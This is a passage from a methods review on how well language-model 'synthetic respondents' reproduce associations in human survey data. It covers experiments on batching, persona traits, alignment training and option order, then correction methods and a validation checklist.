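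Other studies find that simulated surveys make these links too weak. *Beyond the Mean* reports weakened relationships between predictors and answers in a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. *Necessary for What?* (2026) used 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey and 27 from the American part of an international survey on national identity and citizenship. Each persona had 15 demographic traits. The simulated groups were too alike. The simulations mostly preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes.

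The topic of the questions could explain why these findings differ, if models exaggerate differences on subjects where groups have well-known positions and miss them elsewhere. Ratto's results offer some support, since the direction of the error changed with the topic. On some questions, the models erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating other differences by education, sex and race.

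But topic can't be the whole explanation, because Ratto also found that different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. In Kim and colleagues' climate study, too, Llama 3 narrowed the gap between conservatives and moderates, while GPT-5 widened it. Links with circumstances also differed across studies, persisting in *Necessary for What?* but partly disappearing in Ratto's tests, perhaps because the questions were different. A persona's stated income nearly reveals the answer to some questions about money, but not whether that person could get a medical appointment.

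The trait used to form the groups seems to matter at least as much as the topic. Bang and colleagues found exaggerated party gaps in all three of their surveys, and Chen and colleagues' most extreme cases involved political views. Ratto did not group respondents by party or ideology, which may be one reason for the more mixed results. But gaps between demographic groups can be exaggerated too, as with the gender gap in liking Broadway musicals.

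The pattern would fit Ma and colleagues' suggestion that models learn stereotypes from internet text. Models would then exaggerate the link between a trait and a question where a stereotype exists, and miss real differences that people seldom write about. This explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because almost any exaggerated gap can be attributed to a stereotype. Researchers could test it better by first asking people to guess the gaps, as the American environmental survey described earlier did for the two parties, and then checking whether simulations err in the same direction as the guesses and by a similar amount.

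## Experiments on what the model is told and how it is asked

A comparison with a human survey can show that an association is too strong, but it seldom shows why. Stereotypes in the training text, the persona, the list of answer options and the text the model has already written could all produce the same error. Cummins's comparison of 66 configurations showed that the set-up matters a great deal, but not how any one choice creates an association. Several newer experiments change only one part of the procedure, so they give better evidence about causes.

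### Ten respondents in one request

Some researchers save time by having a model answer for many personas in a single reply. Robinson cites two applied studies that requested up to fifty respondents at once. Respondents simulated this way are not independent, because the model's answers for earlier personas are part of its input when it answers for later ones.

Robinson measured the effect with 2,000 personas from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. For each persona, the model gave 19 numerical answers on subjects such as trust, happiness and income. Every prompt contained three examples of real people's traits and answers. The model answered for one persona per request in one condition and for ten in the other. Both conditions used the same personas, examples, questions and temperature.

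Robinson subtracted each country's average from the answers to remove differences between countries, then calculated a correlation for each of the 171 pairs formed by the 19 answers. Robinson compared these correlations with those from almost 20,000 other real respondents.

| | Average strength of the correlations | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.193 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one per request | 0.360 | 0.183 |
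| Qwen3.8-27B, ten per request | 0.459 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one per request | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ten per request | 0.596 | 0.415 |

Sharing a request raised the error by about half for Qwen and more than doubled it for Llama. Sampling error is small, since the real people behind the 2,000 personas differ from the larger human sample by only 0.018 on average.

The simulated correlations were wrong mainly in their strength. With ten respondents per request, they still had a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the human ones. When Robinson multiplied all the simulated correlations by the single factor that best fitted the human data, the error fell to about 0.10 for both request sizes. The simulated correlations matched the human pattern far better than in the study of musical tastes, although Robinson's correlations have a sign and the prompts included real people's answers.

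But even when each persona had its own request, the correlations were almost twice as strong as among people. Sharing a request accounts for a little over a third of Qwen's total exaggeration and about three fifths of Llama's. The error for one-person requests is also hardly lower than the 0.193 a researcher would get by assuming that no two answers are correlated.

One possible explanation for the rest of the exaggeration is that the model still wrote all 19 answers for a person in one reply, as in Lam and colleagues' fast sampling, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Robinson did not vary this. Shared requests also can't explain the excess that Suchecki and Florès found, because their models answered each question in a separate conversation.

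Ten-person requests produced distributions of single answers that were slightly closer to the human ones, so a researcher who checked only those distributions would choose the design with the worse correlations.

### Changing which earlier answers go together

A shared request contains other people's personas and their answers, and either could affect the next respondent. To isolate the effect of the answers, Robinson wrote them for the model and changed only how they were combined.

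In the health prompts, the model received ten identical personas, with answers already filled in for the first nine. These answers always used the same nine values for body mass index (20 to 36) and the same nine for daily sitting time (120 to 600 minutes). People with a higher index sat for longer in one version, sat for less time in another, and in a third the two were uncorrelated. The model then answered for the tenth person. A second set of prompts did the same with trust in parliament and trust in the courts.

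The personas are identical, so they can't create a link. Each variable has the same values in every version, so its average and spread can't explain different results. Robinson also rotated the order of the nine people so that each value appeared equally often in each position. Only the pairing of the values differs between versions, so a change in the new answers must come from the text already in the prompt.

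The table shows the correlation between the two answers among the newly generated tenth respondents.

| Pairing of the earlier answers | High with high | Uncorrelated | High with low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, health | 0.963 | 0.182 | −0.670 |
| Qwen, political trust | 0.985 | 0.145 | −0.647 |
| Llama, health | 0.837 | undefined | −0.329 |
| Llama, political trust | 0.725 | −0.173 | 0.041 |

Earlier answers can therefore create a strong association, or reverse one, even when the personas give no reason for it. The model may pick up the relationship between the two variables, or it may continue each list of numbers separately. If both lists are rising, continuing them produces two high values, which look like an association. Robinson removed the average answer for each order of the nine people, which should weaken such an effect, and the contrast shrank but did not disappear. Llama's results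 on political trust don't suggest simple copying, because its correlation was lower after uncorrelated answers than after negatively correlated ones.

Robinson then let the model write the earlier answers itself and tested how blocking them from its internal calculations changed the next respondent's answers. With nine earlier respondents in the health survey, blocking their answers reduced Qwen's correlation error from 0.367 to 0.197 and Llama's from 0.577 to 0.300.

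Qwen's error fell from 0.324 to 0.213 even when it was shown only one earlier respondent's answers. One person's answers contain no correlation to copy, so the model did not need to detect a pattern across people for its error to fall.

Weakening correlations that are too strong can reduce the error even if the model doesn't reproduce the pattern of relationships any better. When the answers were hidden, Llama's match with the human pattern fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72, while Qwen's rose from 0.85 to 0.89. The distributions of single answers got worse for both models.

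The other personas in the prompt had a smaller effect than the earlier answers. Qwen's error was 0.198 when the prompt contained only the target's persona, 0.247 when it contained ten personas but no earlier answers, and 0.363 when it also contained the answers from the previous nine personas.

### Giving, withholding and swapping traits

Most personas contain the same traits that researchers later use to compare groups. If a simulation shows a gap between rich and poor, the model may have reacted to the income stated in the prompt, or it may have used other information about each person. The audit in *Necessary for What?* separates these two explanations by giving some respondents the wrong traits.

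Every prompt contained eight answers that a real American had given to other questions in the same survey. The researchers added that person's 15 recorded traits, the traits of a randomly chosen respondent, or no traits, and read the model's probability for each answer option. They then checked whether each model reproduced 1,281 group differences in Pew's 2019 survey, all of which were at least 5 percentage points among the human respondents and too large to attribute to chance. They counted a difference as reproduced if the model's gap met the same two criteria and had the same direction.

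| Traits in the prompt | Real differences reproduced (median of 11 open models) |
|---|---|
| None, only earlier answers | 23% |
| The respondent's own | 42% |
| Another person's, grouped by the respondents' real traits | 12% |
| Another person's, grouped by the traits shown | 36% |

When the researchers swapped the traits, the simulated group differences mostly followed the label in the prompt, despite the eight real answers also included there. Among real people, those with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the swapped simulation, the gap was 51 points between personas labelled with these incomes, but 2 points when the simulated answers were grouped by people's real incomes.

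A statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions also followed the label, but it made more use of the earlier answers. When the traits were swapped, it still reproduced 27% of the differences between the respondents' real groups.

The researchers also removed traits step by step to see which ones the models needed. Dropping five of the 15, including religion, only lowered the overall result from 42% to 40%, but the share of religious differences the models reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. The statistical model still reproduced half of the religious differences without being told anyone's religion, so the remaining traits and answers contained much of the necessary information. The language models, however, usually need to be told a trait to reproduce its link with an answer.

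Telling a model a respondent's traits is often not enough to reproduce differences between groups, though. In the Pew survey, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. When the prompt included religion, seven of the 11 models reversed this difference. Models given the right traits reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes.

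The typical simulated gap was only about a fifth as large as the human one, so following labels does not necessarily exaggerate associations. A gap can come entirely from the label and still be too small.

The earlier answers in the prompt are probably not why the gaps were so small. With those answers removed, models with the right traits reproduced about as many differences as before, 40% in the Pew survey. Reading probabilities can't fully explain the small gaps either, because Bang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also used probabilities and found exaggeration.

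The choice of trait seems to matter more. Simulated differences by income reached 0.71 of their human size, while the median simulated difference in attitudes by religion was zero. Still, a program that always takes the most likely answer could turn some of these small gaps into large ones.

The swaps are strong evidence that the traits in the persona directly cause most simulated group differences. They don't show why a model exaggerates the effect of one trait and ignores another. The audit also compared groups one question at a time, so it did not test links between answers.

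### A persona or no persona

Removing the persona completely looks like an even simpler test. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 31 questions from the World Values Survey and about 2,350 Americans, which gave more than 70,000 combinations of person and question. The personas stated up to eight traits, including age, education, income, religion and ethnicity, but not party or ideology. The two models were Llama 2 13B, from 2023, and the small Qwen3 4B.

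| Agreement with the real person's answer | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |

Neither overall difference between the two prompts is statistically significant, but this does not show that the persona had no effect on associations. Without a persona, the model receives the same prompt for everyone, so its answers can be linked to age or income only by chance. A simulation with no real associations therefore scored about as well as one that might have had many.

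This is possible because associations of a realistic size barely affect agreement with individuals. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size are worried about the climate, which gives a V of 0.20. With a perfect persona effect, a simulation draws answers from the correct shares in each group and agrees with the real person 52% of the time. A simulation that ignores the groups and draws from the overall share agrees 50% of the time.

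Taday Morocho and colleagues also found that personas mainly shifted errors from one group to another. Llama's agreement with low-income respondents rose from 34.7% to 36.6%, while its agreement with middle-income respondents fell from 37.9% to 36.7%. These shifts were not statistically significant in the paper's tests. The largest shifts occurred in small groups, where chance has more influence.

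The study is reasonable evidence that demographic personas don't make small models much better at predicting individuals. It doesn't show whether the personas produced associations that were too strong, too weak or about right. The team could find out by calculating V between each trait and the answers it has already collected.

### Before and after alignment training

Training may also explain the exaggerated links. A base model has only learned to continue text, while developers train an aligned model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and give answers people prefer. Li and colleagues suspected that this further training makes answers too uniform, but they tested only aligned models.

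*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral. In the first study, each prompt described a person by identity and attitude, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and asked for that person's opinion of the group. GPT-4o classified the 5,400 answers.

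The base models' opinions matched the attitude stated in the prompt almost 80% of the time, and the aligned models' opinions matched it about 20 percentage points less often. A third of the prompts stated a dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the aligned models' answers. Alignment weakened the link between persona and answer, mostly for hostile attitudes. For political parties, the base and aligned models were about equally consistent with the persona.

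In the second study, the models received the traits of 1,322 real Americans and listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Here, alignment strengthened the link between the writer's party and the words chosen, as GPT-4o guessed the party correctly more often from the aligned models' words than from the base models'. Except for Llama 3 8B, the aligned models also came closer than the base models to GPT-4o's accuracy on words written by real people.

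That result fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-3, a base model, made too little use of the persona. The experiment compares base and aligned versions of the same models, whereas GPT-3 and ChatGPT are different models. But the prompts also differed, with "I am" sentences for the base models and "you are" sentences plus an extra instruction for the aligned ones. Bisbee and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 suggest that this wording could account for part of the difference.

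Lyman and colleagues cite computer-science research in which alignment reduced the variety of a model's output, but they did not measure whether alignment concentrates answers. Their first study used each combination of identity, attitude and group only once per model, and they do not report the variation among respondents with the same traits in either study.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) provides a more direct measure from factorial surveys, in which respondents judge short descriptions of people or situations whose details vary. The researchers collected 200 answers to each description from base and aligned models. The aligned models' answers had a smaller standard deviation than human answers. The base models gave many more invalid answers, and their valid ones were less stable.

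This supports the idea that alignment narrows the range of answers. The base models' varied answers don't show that they preserved human disagreement, because a model that doesn't use half the description will also give varied answers. To test whether alignment causes exaggerated associations, a researcher would have to give the base and aligned versions the same personas and compare the variance within and between groups.

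### Answer order and labels

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* is an early warning that varied answers can be meaningless. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked 43 models, without personas, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. All the models were biased in how often they chose the option labelled "A", and small models chose it especially often. When the researchers changed the label "B" to "I", small models favoured "I" instead, probably because English sentences often begin with that word.

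The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. After averaging, the base models gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question. The aligned models' answers varied more from question to question but were generally no closer to the census figures. Even for GPT-4, the best of them, only six of the 25 distributions were closer to the census than to an equal share for every option.

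These results also changed the interpretation of earlier work in which models' answers seemed closest to those of groups such as moderates and people with low incomes. Those groups' answers were the most evenly spread over the options, so a model that chose at random would also have seemed to represent them.

The team also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer added to the prompt for the next question. A classifier could tell these questionnaires from real ones more than 90% of the time, and its accuracy was at least 99% for the questions that Argyle and colleagues had used. In Argyle and colleagues' test, GPT-3 had received a real person's other answers, whereas these models saw only their own. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the associations were wrong, because it could also have relied on errors in the overall share of respondents giving each answer.

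The effect of position bias on associations depends on how the researcher orders the options. Suppose half of the simulated answers in the invented survey go to whichever option comes first, and the other half follow the human shares. If the researcher randomizes the order for each respondent, the bias acts like random error, so 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans appear worried, and V falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

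It can also create a spurious link between two answers. Suppose the program picks half of the respondents and reverses the options on every question they answer. With the same bias, two unrelated yes-or-no questions would have a V of 0.25, because the reversal affects both answers. Choosing the order separately for each question avoids this.

Newer models are less sensitive to order, but it still affects them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, roughly 10% of the Claude models' American answers changed with the order. If the order is random, an effect of that size would slightly weaken the link between persona and answer, so it can't explain why recent models so often make that link too strong.

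## Corrections and checks before use

An obvious way to correct exaggerated associations is to adjust the simulated answers until the share giving each answer matches published poll results. Bang and colleagues tried this on 14 questions about climate, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' health care and taxes, then added their own method, which they call latent-predisposition personas. The table shows how strongly answers on different issues were correlated after each step, compared with the correlations in people's answers.

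| Correlation between issues, simulated ÷ human | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Personas with demographics, party and ideology | 1.73 | 2.80 |
| The same, overall shares matched | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| The same, shares matched within each party | 1.21 | 2.03 |
| Latent-predisposition personas, shares matched within each party | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| A second human sample | 1.06 | 1.07 |

Matching the overall answer shares removes little of the excess association. Matching them within each party also corrects the gap between the parties, and together the two adjustments remove about 70% of Qwen's excess but only about 40% of Gemma's. The remaining excess arises within the parties.

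### Personas with lasting disagreements

Random noise would also weaken these correlations, but it would make each persona's answers less consistent. Suppose two answers correlate at 0.60 because both follow from a person's politics. If we add random variation to each answer, as large as the variation already there, the correlation halves to 0.30, but the same persona's answers to a repeated question would correlate at only 0.50. If the added variation is instead a lasting personal quirk, such as a Democrat's dislike of bank regulation, the correlation between issues still falls to 0.30 and the persona keeps giving the same answers.

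Bang and colleagues found that the usual remedies mostly add noise. They tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and longer backstories. On Qwen, the reliability of the answers was then only 33% to 59% of the human level. Their own method has four steps:

1. The program starts with a persona that states age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. It then draws hidden traits at random: how closely the person follows politics, how important each of six values is to them, and how their view on each issue differs from that of people with similar politics.
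2. The model receives the full persona and one question, and the program reads its probability for each answer option.
3. The program sharpens these probabilities, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.15, so that each persona answers consistently.
4. The program shifts the answers along the scale until their shares match published tables, while keeping the personas in the same order.

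In line with Converse's account, the less engaged a persona is, the more often it departs from its political side. These percentages follow from the thresholds in the paper:

| Political engagement | Share of personas | View on an issue "about the same" as similar people | "Somewhat" different | "Noticeably" different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | no differences stated | – | – |
| Middle | 35% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
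| Low | 40% | 19% | 34% | 47% |

One example is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate, noticeably more liberal on regulating banks, and noticeably more conservative on taxes.

Once its settings are fixed, the method needs only aggregate results, not individuals' answers. It uses the overall result for each question and, for the main results, the results among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Pollsters routinely publish both, but only for questions they have already asked. The party results also fix the association between party and answer in advance, so matching that association is no evidence that the model understands partisanship. When Bang and colleagues used only the overall results for the General Social Survey, the simulated party gap was 0.65 of the human gap with Qwen and 0.76 with Gemma.

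The largest gain on Qwen was in reliability, which rose from 0.52 to 0.95 of the human level. Over ten days, real respondents switched sides of the scale in 8.1% of cases, the new personas in 7.4%, and the alternatives in 15% to 18%. The error across all correlations hardly changed (1.68, compared with 1.65 for ordinary personas with the same party tables), but it no longer depended on noisy answers. On Gemma, the error fell from 2.64 to 1.84, but the personas became more stable than people, switching sides in only 0.4% of cases.

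A fairer comparison holds reliability equal, at 90% of the human level. In that comparison, the new personas had the lowest correlation error for each of two open models on each of three surveys. The best alternative had more error than a second human sample, and the new personas removed between about a fifth and two thirds of that excess. This result is more convincing because Bang and colleagues had chosen the settings on one survey and changed only the names of the issues for the other two.

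Not all of the improvement comes from the language model. When the researchers left the hidden traits out of the prompt and instead shifted each persona's answer probabilities by a matching amount, Qwen's error at equal reliability was nearly as low (1.74 instead of 1.65), but Gemma's was much higher (2.46 instead of 1.70). Irrelevant details of similar length, such as hobbies, helped much less with both models.

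The method also requires the researcher to name every issue in advance. When the personas stated views on three issues, correlations involving the two unmentioned issues were as inflated as before. GPT-6.1-Sol also applied each stated difference to every question on that issue, which made correlations within an issue about twice as strong as among people. With party tables, its correlation error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for an alternative.

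### Training on what groups write

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected text, changes the model instead of the persona. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared it with persona prompting on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups, including men, women, Germans, Latin Americans, liberals and conservatives. For persona prompting, they told the small model Phi-3 to answer as a member of the group. For fine-tuning, they used OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions.

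The fine-tuned model matched the human answer shares better than persona prompting did, but its correlations were slightly further from the human ones. Neither method matched the correlations well. A researcher who compared only the answer shares would therefore have chosen the method with the less accurate correlations.

Unlike most other studies, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers and then correlated these averages across the ten groups. The correlations show whether groups that value family more also respect authority more, but not whether individuals who value family more do. Averaging also removes disagreement within groups, so group averages can be very strongly correlated even when individual opinions are only weakly correlated.

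The study fine-tuned only one small model, using text from Reddit rather than survey answers, so it doesn't rule out fine-tuning in general. Shi and Haupt also tried further training to reduce the excess correlations among their simulated philosophers, but according to Bang and colleagues it helped only partly.

### A generator without a language model

A simulation can look good because the task is easy. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested for this in their audit of 37 models. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. Each model answered for the same 100 of these employees, using 11 facts about each person, such as age, role and sector.

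The comparison method was a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that contains no language model. It uses human answers to calculate the share of people choosing each option and the correlation between each pair of questions. For each artificial respondent, the program draws one number per question from normal distributions with those correlations. It then turns the numbers into answers so that, if 30% of people chose the lowest option, the lowest 30% of the numbers become that option. The artificial sample therefore has roughly the human shares and correlations, although the program never processes the meaning of a question.

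The overall score in the table runs from 0 to 1. It combines the answer shares, the correlations, the reliability of a scale, one chain of associations and differences between demographic groups.

| Compared with all 263 employees | Overall score | Match with the pattern of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 | 0.81 |
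| MiniMax-M3, the best model overall | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest-scoring model | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The best model only equalled the copula, and the other 36 scored lower. The best model moves clearly ahead of the copula, however, if group differences and the chain of associations are weighted more heavily.

The copula was built from data on 163 people who are also in the 263-person benchmark, which gives it an advantage. The scoring also favours the language models, because the correlation measure compares only the pattern of associations and not their strength, which the models usually exaggerate.

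For someone who already has answers from 163 people, the result means these models offer little that a cheap statistical program can't. The copula can't replace more interviews, because the 10,000 respondents it can generate contain no more information than the 163 people it was fitted to.

Comparing the language models with a copula may be unfair, because the copula needs human answers to the questions that the simulation is supposed to make it unnecessary to ask. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė responded to this objection by giving a copula the same 11 facts about each person that the models had received. This did not improve its score on people left out of the fitting. But that copula had still learned from human answers, so the test shows only that the 11 facts add little, and the comparison may still be unfair. Their other test is more relevant. They showed language models examples of real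 people's answers, and this did not close the gap between the models and the copula.

The objection is sound for a new questionnaire. A copula needs data, whereas some models, given none, reproduced the pattern of correlations about as well as 163 people's answers did. But the models varied widely, and a researcher without human data can't tell whether a model that did well on other questions will also do well on the new ones.

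The audit also shows how simulated data could mislead a researcher looking for new theories. The original study of these employees found that positive attitudes to change go with higher engagement, which in turn goes with better performance. The estimated effect along this chain was 0.16 among people, but the median for the models was 0.42. The researchers also tested seven other chains that had no detectable effect among people, and the models' pooled answers showed a significant effect for four of them.

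Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the simulated answers and used it to predict real people's performance. The average R² was −0.14, worse than predicting the mean for everyone. A regression fitted to human answers reached 0.28, and only four of the 37 models matched it.

### Rectification with a small human sample

Instead of improving the simulated answers, a researcher can estimate their error and subtract it. This is called rectification. It requires real answers from a small random sample of people, simulated answers for those same people, and simulated answers for a much larger group whose traits are known:

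corrected average = λ × (average simulated answer in the large group) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) in the small sample

Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated respondents worry about the climate. In a separate sample of 100 people, 48% worry, but 62% of their simulated counterparts do. With λ set to 1, the corrected share is 60% + (48% − 62%) = 46%. With λ set to 0, the estimate uses only the 100 human answers. The usual method is to choose the λ that gives the most precise estimate.

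Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on three averages: Americans' daily calorie intake, how they compare their standard of living with their parents', and how they rate the Supreme Court's political neutrality. They used four models and several prompting and fine-tuning methods. Uncorrected averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and the best λ, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

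Most of that accuracy comes from the human answers. The average λ was only 0.05 to 0.30, and 100 randomly chosen people would give an unbiased estimate on their own. The simulation's benefit is extra precision, which Krsteski and colleagues express as a gain in effective sample size. The gain averaged 1% to 7% and never exceeded 14%, so 100 interviews combined with the simulation were at most as precise as 114 interviews alone.

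The gain is small and depends on how well the simulated answers predict individuals' real answers. If simulated and real answers correlate at r and the simulated group is very large, the gain is 1 / (1 − r²) − 1. The correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini would give a gain of about 9%.

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method only on averages, so their results don't show that it corrects associations. In one test, they shifted all the simulated answers by the same amount to match the corrected overall average. This reduced the error for six of seven demographic groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Such a shift can't correct an association because it doesn't change the gaps between groups. The individual simulated answers also remain biased, so new cross-tables calculated from them will have the old errors.

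Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that rectification methods can, in principle, also keep a simulation from biasing regression coefficients, if the methods' assumptions hold. A researcher could also correct each group's share separately and calculate V from the corrected shares. In the invented survey, this would turn the simulated 95% and 5% back into roughly 70% and 30%.

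It would take many interviews, however. With 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, the 40-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so V could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.58. The simulation would narrow this range only if it could predict which Democrats worry. If its answers depend only on party, it adds no information to the human sample.

### Matching the check to the use

Since no repair is complete, researchers have to check each simulation for its intended purpose. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish three purposes, each with its own test. Researchers who want to fill in missing answers should check the predictions for individuals, those who want a realistic spread of opinion should check the whole distribution of answers, and those who study group differences should check the relationships between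 variables. They refuse to combine the results into one score, because good individual predictions can't make up for a wrong relationship.

The framework was applied to more than 10,000 Europeans' attitudes to artificial intelligence, using four models. On general attitudes, all four put the education groups in nearly the right order. But the differences between the groups were 1.06 times as large as among the human respondents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 3.4 times as large with Grok 4.1 Fast.

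Claude's figure of 1.06 is close to 1, a perfect match, but its answers had only 54% of the human spread. Education would therefore account for nearly four times as large a share of the variation as among people (1.06 / 0.54, squared). The ratio that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues use for group differences can't reveal this exaggeration, so a check also needs V or η².

Researchers can run some checks before paying for a large survey. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models rate how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person. One check was for logical consistency, which requires the average person's rating to lie between the men's and the women's. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition for at least 80% of claims. However, the test is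 hard to pass for a model that makes no distinction between men and women. If all three ratings differ only by chance, the average person's will fall in the middle only a third of the time.

The other check uses differences experts are confident about. They expect men and women to disagree about claims on abortion but not about "A circle is round." No model passed both parts. GPT-3.5 produced gender gaps on the uncontroversial claims, while GPT-4 produced almost none on abortion. GPT-4.1 failed because of a gap of 0.12 points on a six-point scale, which was statistically significant but too small to matter much. It is therefore better to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as a failure. Fine-tuning on 40 human-rated claims let GPT-3.5 pass every test of expected gaps, but its ratings became less logically consistent.

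Checks should include relationships that are not found in people. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

For a study that depends on associations, these ideas lead to the following procedure:

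1. **Name the relation and the use.** Write down which variables matter, whether the study needs only the direction or also the strength, and how large an error in V would change the decision. Add one relation that should be strong and one that should be absent.
2. **Run the cheap checks.** See whether the model produces the expected gap, no gap where there should be none, and an overall answer that lies between the groups' answers. If it fails, change the set-up before paying for interviews.
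3. **Build a human benchmark of equal size.** Ask real people the same questions and split them at random into halves A and B. Simulate half A, with one answer per person and no averaging over runs or models. Equal sizes give V a similar upward bias in each sample, and the difference between A and B shows how much V varies by chance.
4. **Look for constant answers.** List every question on which all or nearly all simulated respondents agree, and count the lost associations as failures.
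5. **Compare the level of V.** Calculate the signed and the absolute difference from the human values, and check the overall answer shares and the spread within groups to see where an error comes from.
6. **Compare the pattern.** With many pairs of variables, correlate the simulated V values with the human ones, and compare the result with the correlation between A and B.
7. **Check the direction.** Read the group percentages or the signs of the correlations, since V has no sign.

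The size of the human sample limits what the procedure can detect. For a V of about 0.40, two samples of 500 people from the same population can easily differ by 0.11, and two samples of 100 by 0.25. With 100 people in each half, a simulated V of 0.60 might therefore differ from the human value only by chance.

The table shows how the results might look for 1,000 people in two halves of 500.

| Invented values of V | People, half A | People, half B | Simulation of half A | Finding |
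|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party and worry about climate | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.68 | right direction, too strong |
| Party and support for a fuel tax | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 | right strength, parties reversed |
| Home ownership and worry | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.29 | spurious |
| Party and belief in climate change | 0.25 | 0.21 | undefined | every simulated respondent believes |

Researchers could not use this simulation to plan the size of a survey about climate worry, because they would interview far too few people. It correctly identifies the party that worries more, but it got the direction wrong on the fuel tax, so researchers should not trust it for the direction of any link they can't check against human data.
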